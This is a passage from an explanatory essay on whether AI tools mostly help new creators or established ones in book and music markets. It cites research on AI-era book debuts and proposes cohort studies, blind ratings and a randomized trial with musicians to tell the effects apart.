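In the arts, newcomers are already selling work made with AI. AI images expanded the stock-image market most in small, specialised subjects, where one person can serve buyers that a large agency would ignore. In the book study, almost none of the books with substantial AI text had a traditional publisher to market them. The top-earning author name among these books brought in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's share.

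### Why they might favour creators with an audience

When anyone can make a competent novel or song, competence no longer sets a creator apart, and more works compete for the same limited attention. An established author can tell her readers about a new title, while a newcomer has to buy advertising or hope for a recommendation. Studios with their own distribution have a similar advantage. If AI also makes unknown creators' work more alike, buyers may have more reason to choose a name they know.

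Reimers and Waldfogel provide the best evidence for this view. In the categories studied, authors who debuted after language models spread were less likely to write one of a month's 500 most-rated new books and more likely to write one with fewer ratings. One author's 456 titles in the sample had 37 ratings in total. The extra books improved the choice further down the rankings, but not among the 100 most popular releases in each category.

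But established authors have both more practice and more readers, so their success does not show which of the two matters. Newcomers may also differ from earlier ones because a book now takes so little effort. In a revised abstract, Reimers and Waldfogel attribute most of the difference in popularity between AI and human books to who writes them. A talented newcomer today may do as well as one in 2019, but this would be harder to see in the averages.

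### How to tell which effect is stronger

Both accounts predict more new works and lower average sales per work, so those figures can't show which is right. A better test would follow everyone who published a first book or song in a given year and measure their share of total revenue three years later. If that share is higher than it was for people who started before AI, and is spread across many of the newcomers rather than a few, small producers are gaining. The count has to include people who gave up, because leaving them out would make the group look more successful than it was.

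Researchers could separate skill from fame by asking readers or listeners to rate works without the creator's name. If well-known creators sell far more than unknown ones whose work people rate just as highly, and that gap has grown since 2022, then an existing audience and marketing have become more valuable.

Researchers could get even more convincing evidence by randomly giving musicians with few followers a good AI tool, an advertising budget, both or neither, and tracking their income for a year or two. If the tool alone raises their income, access is valuable by itself. If it helps only those who also get advertising, cheaper tools will mostly benefit people who can already afford to promote their work.

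Such an experiment would need many people, because creative incomes vary so much. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 people divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would therefore take about 1,600 musicians in each group, five times as many as in each half of the Kenyan study. A streaming service could recruit them more easily than a university, and it already has records of when each artist started, how many followers they have and how much it pays them.
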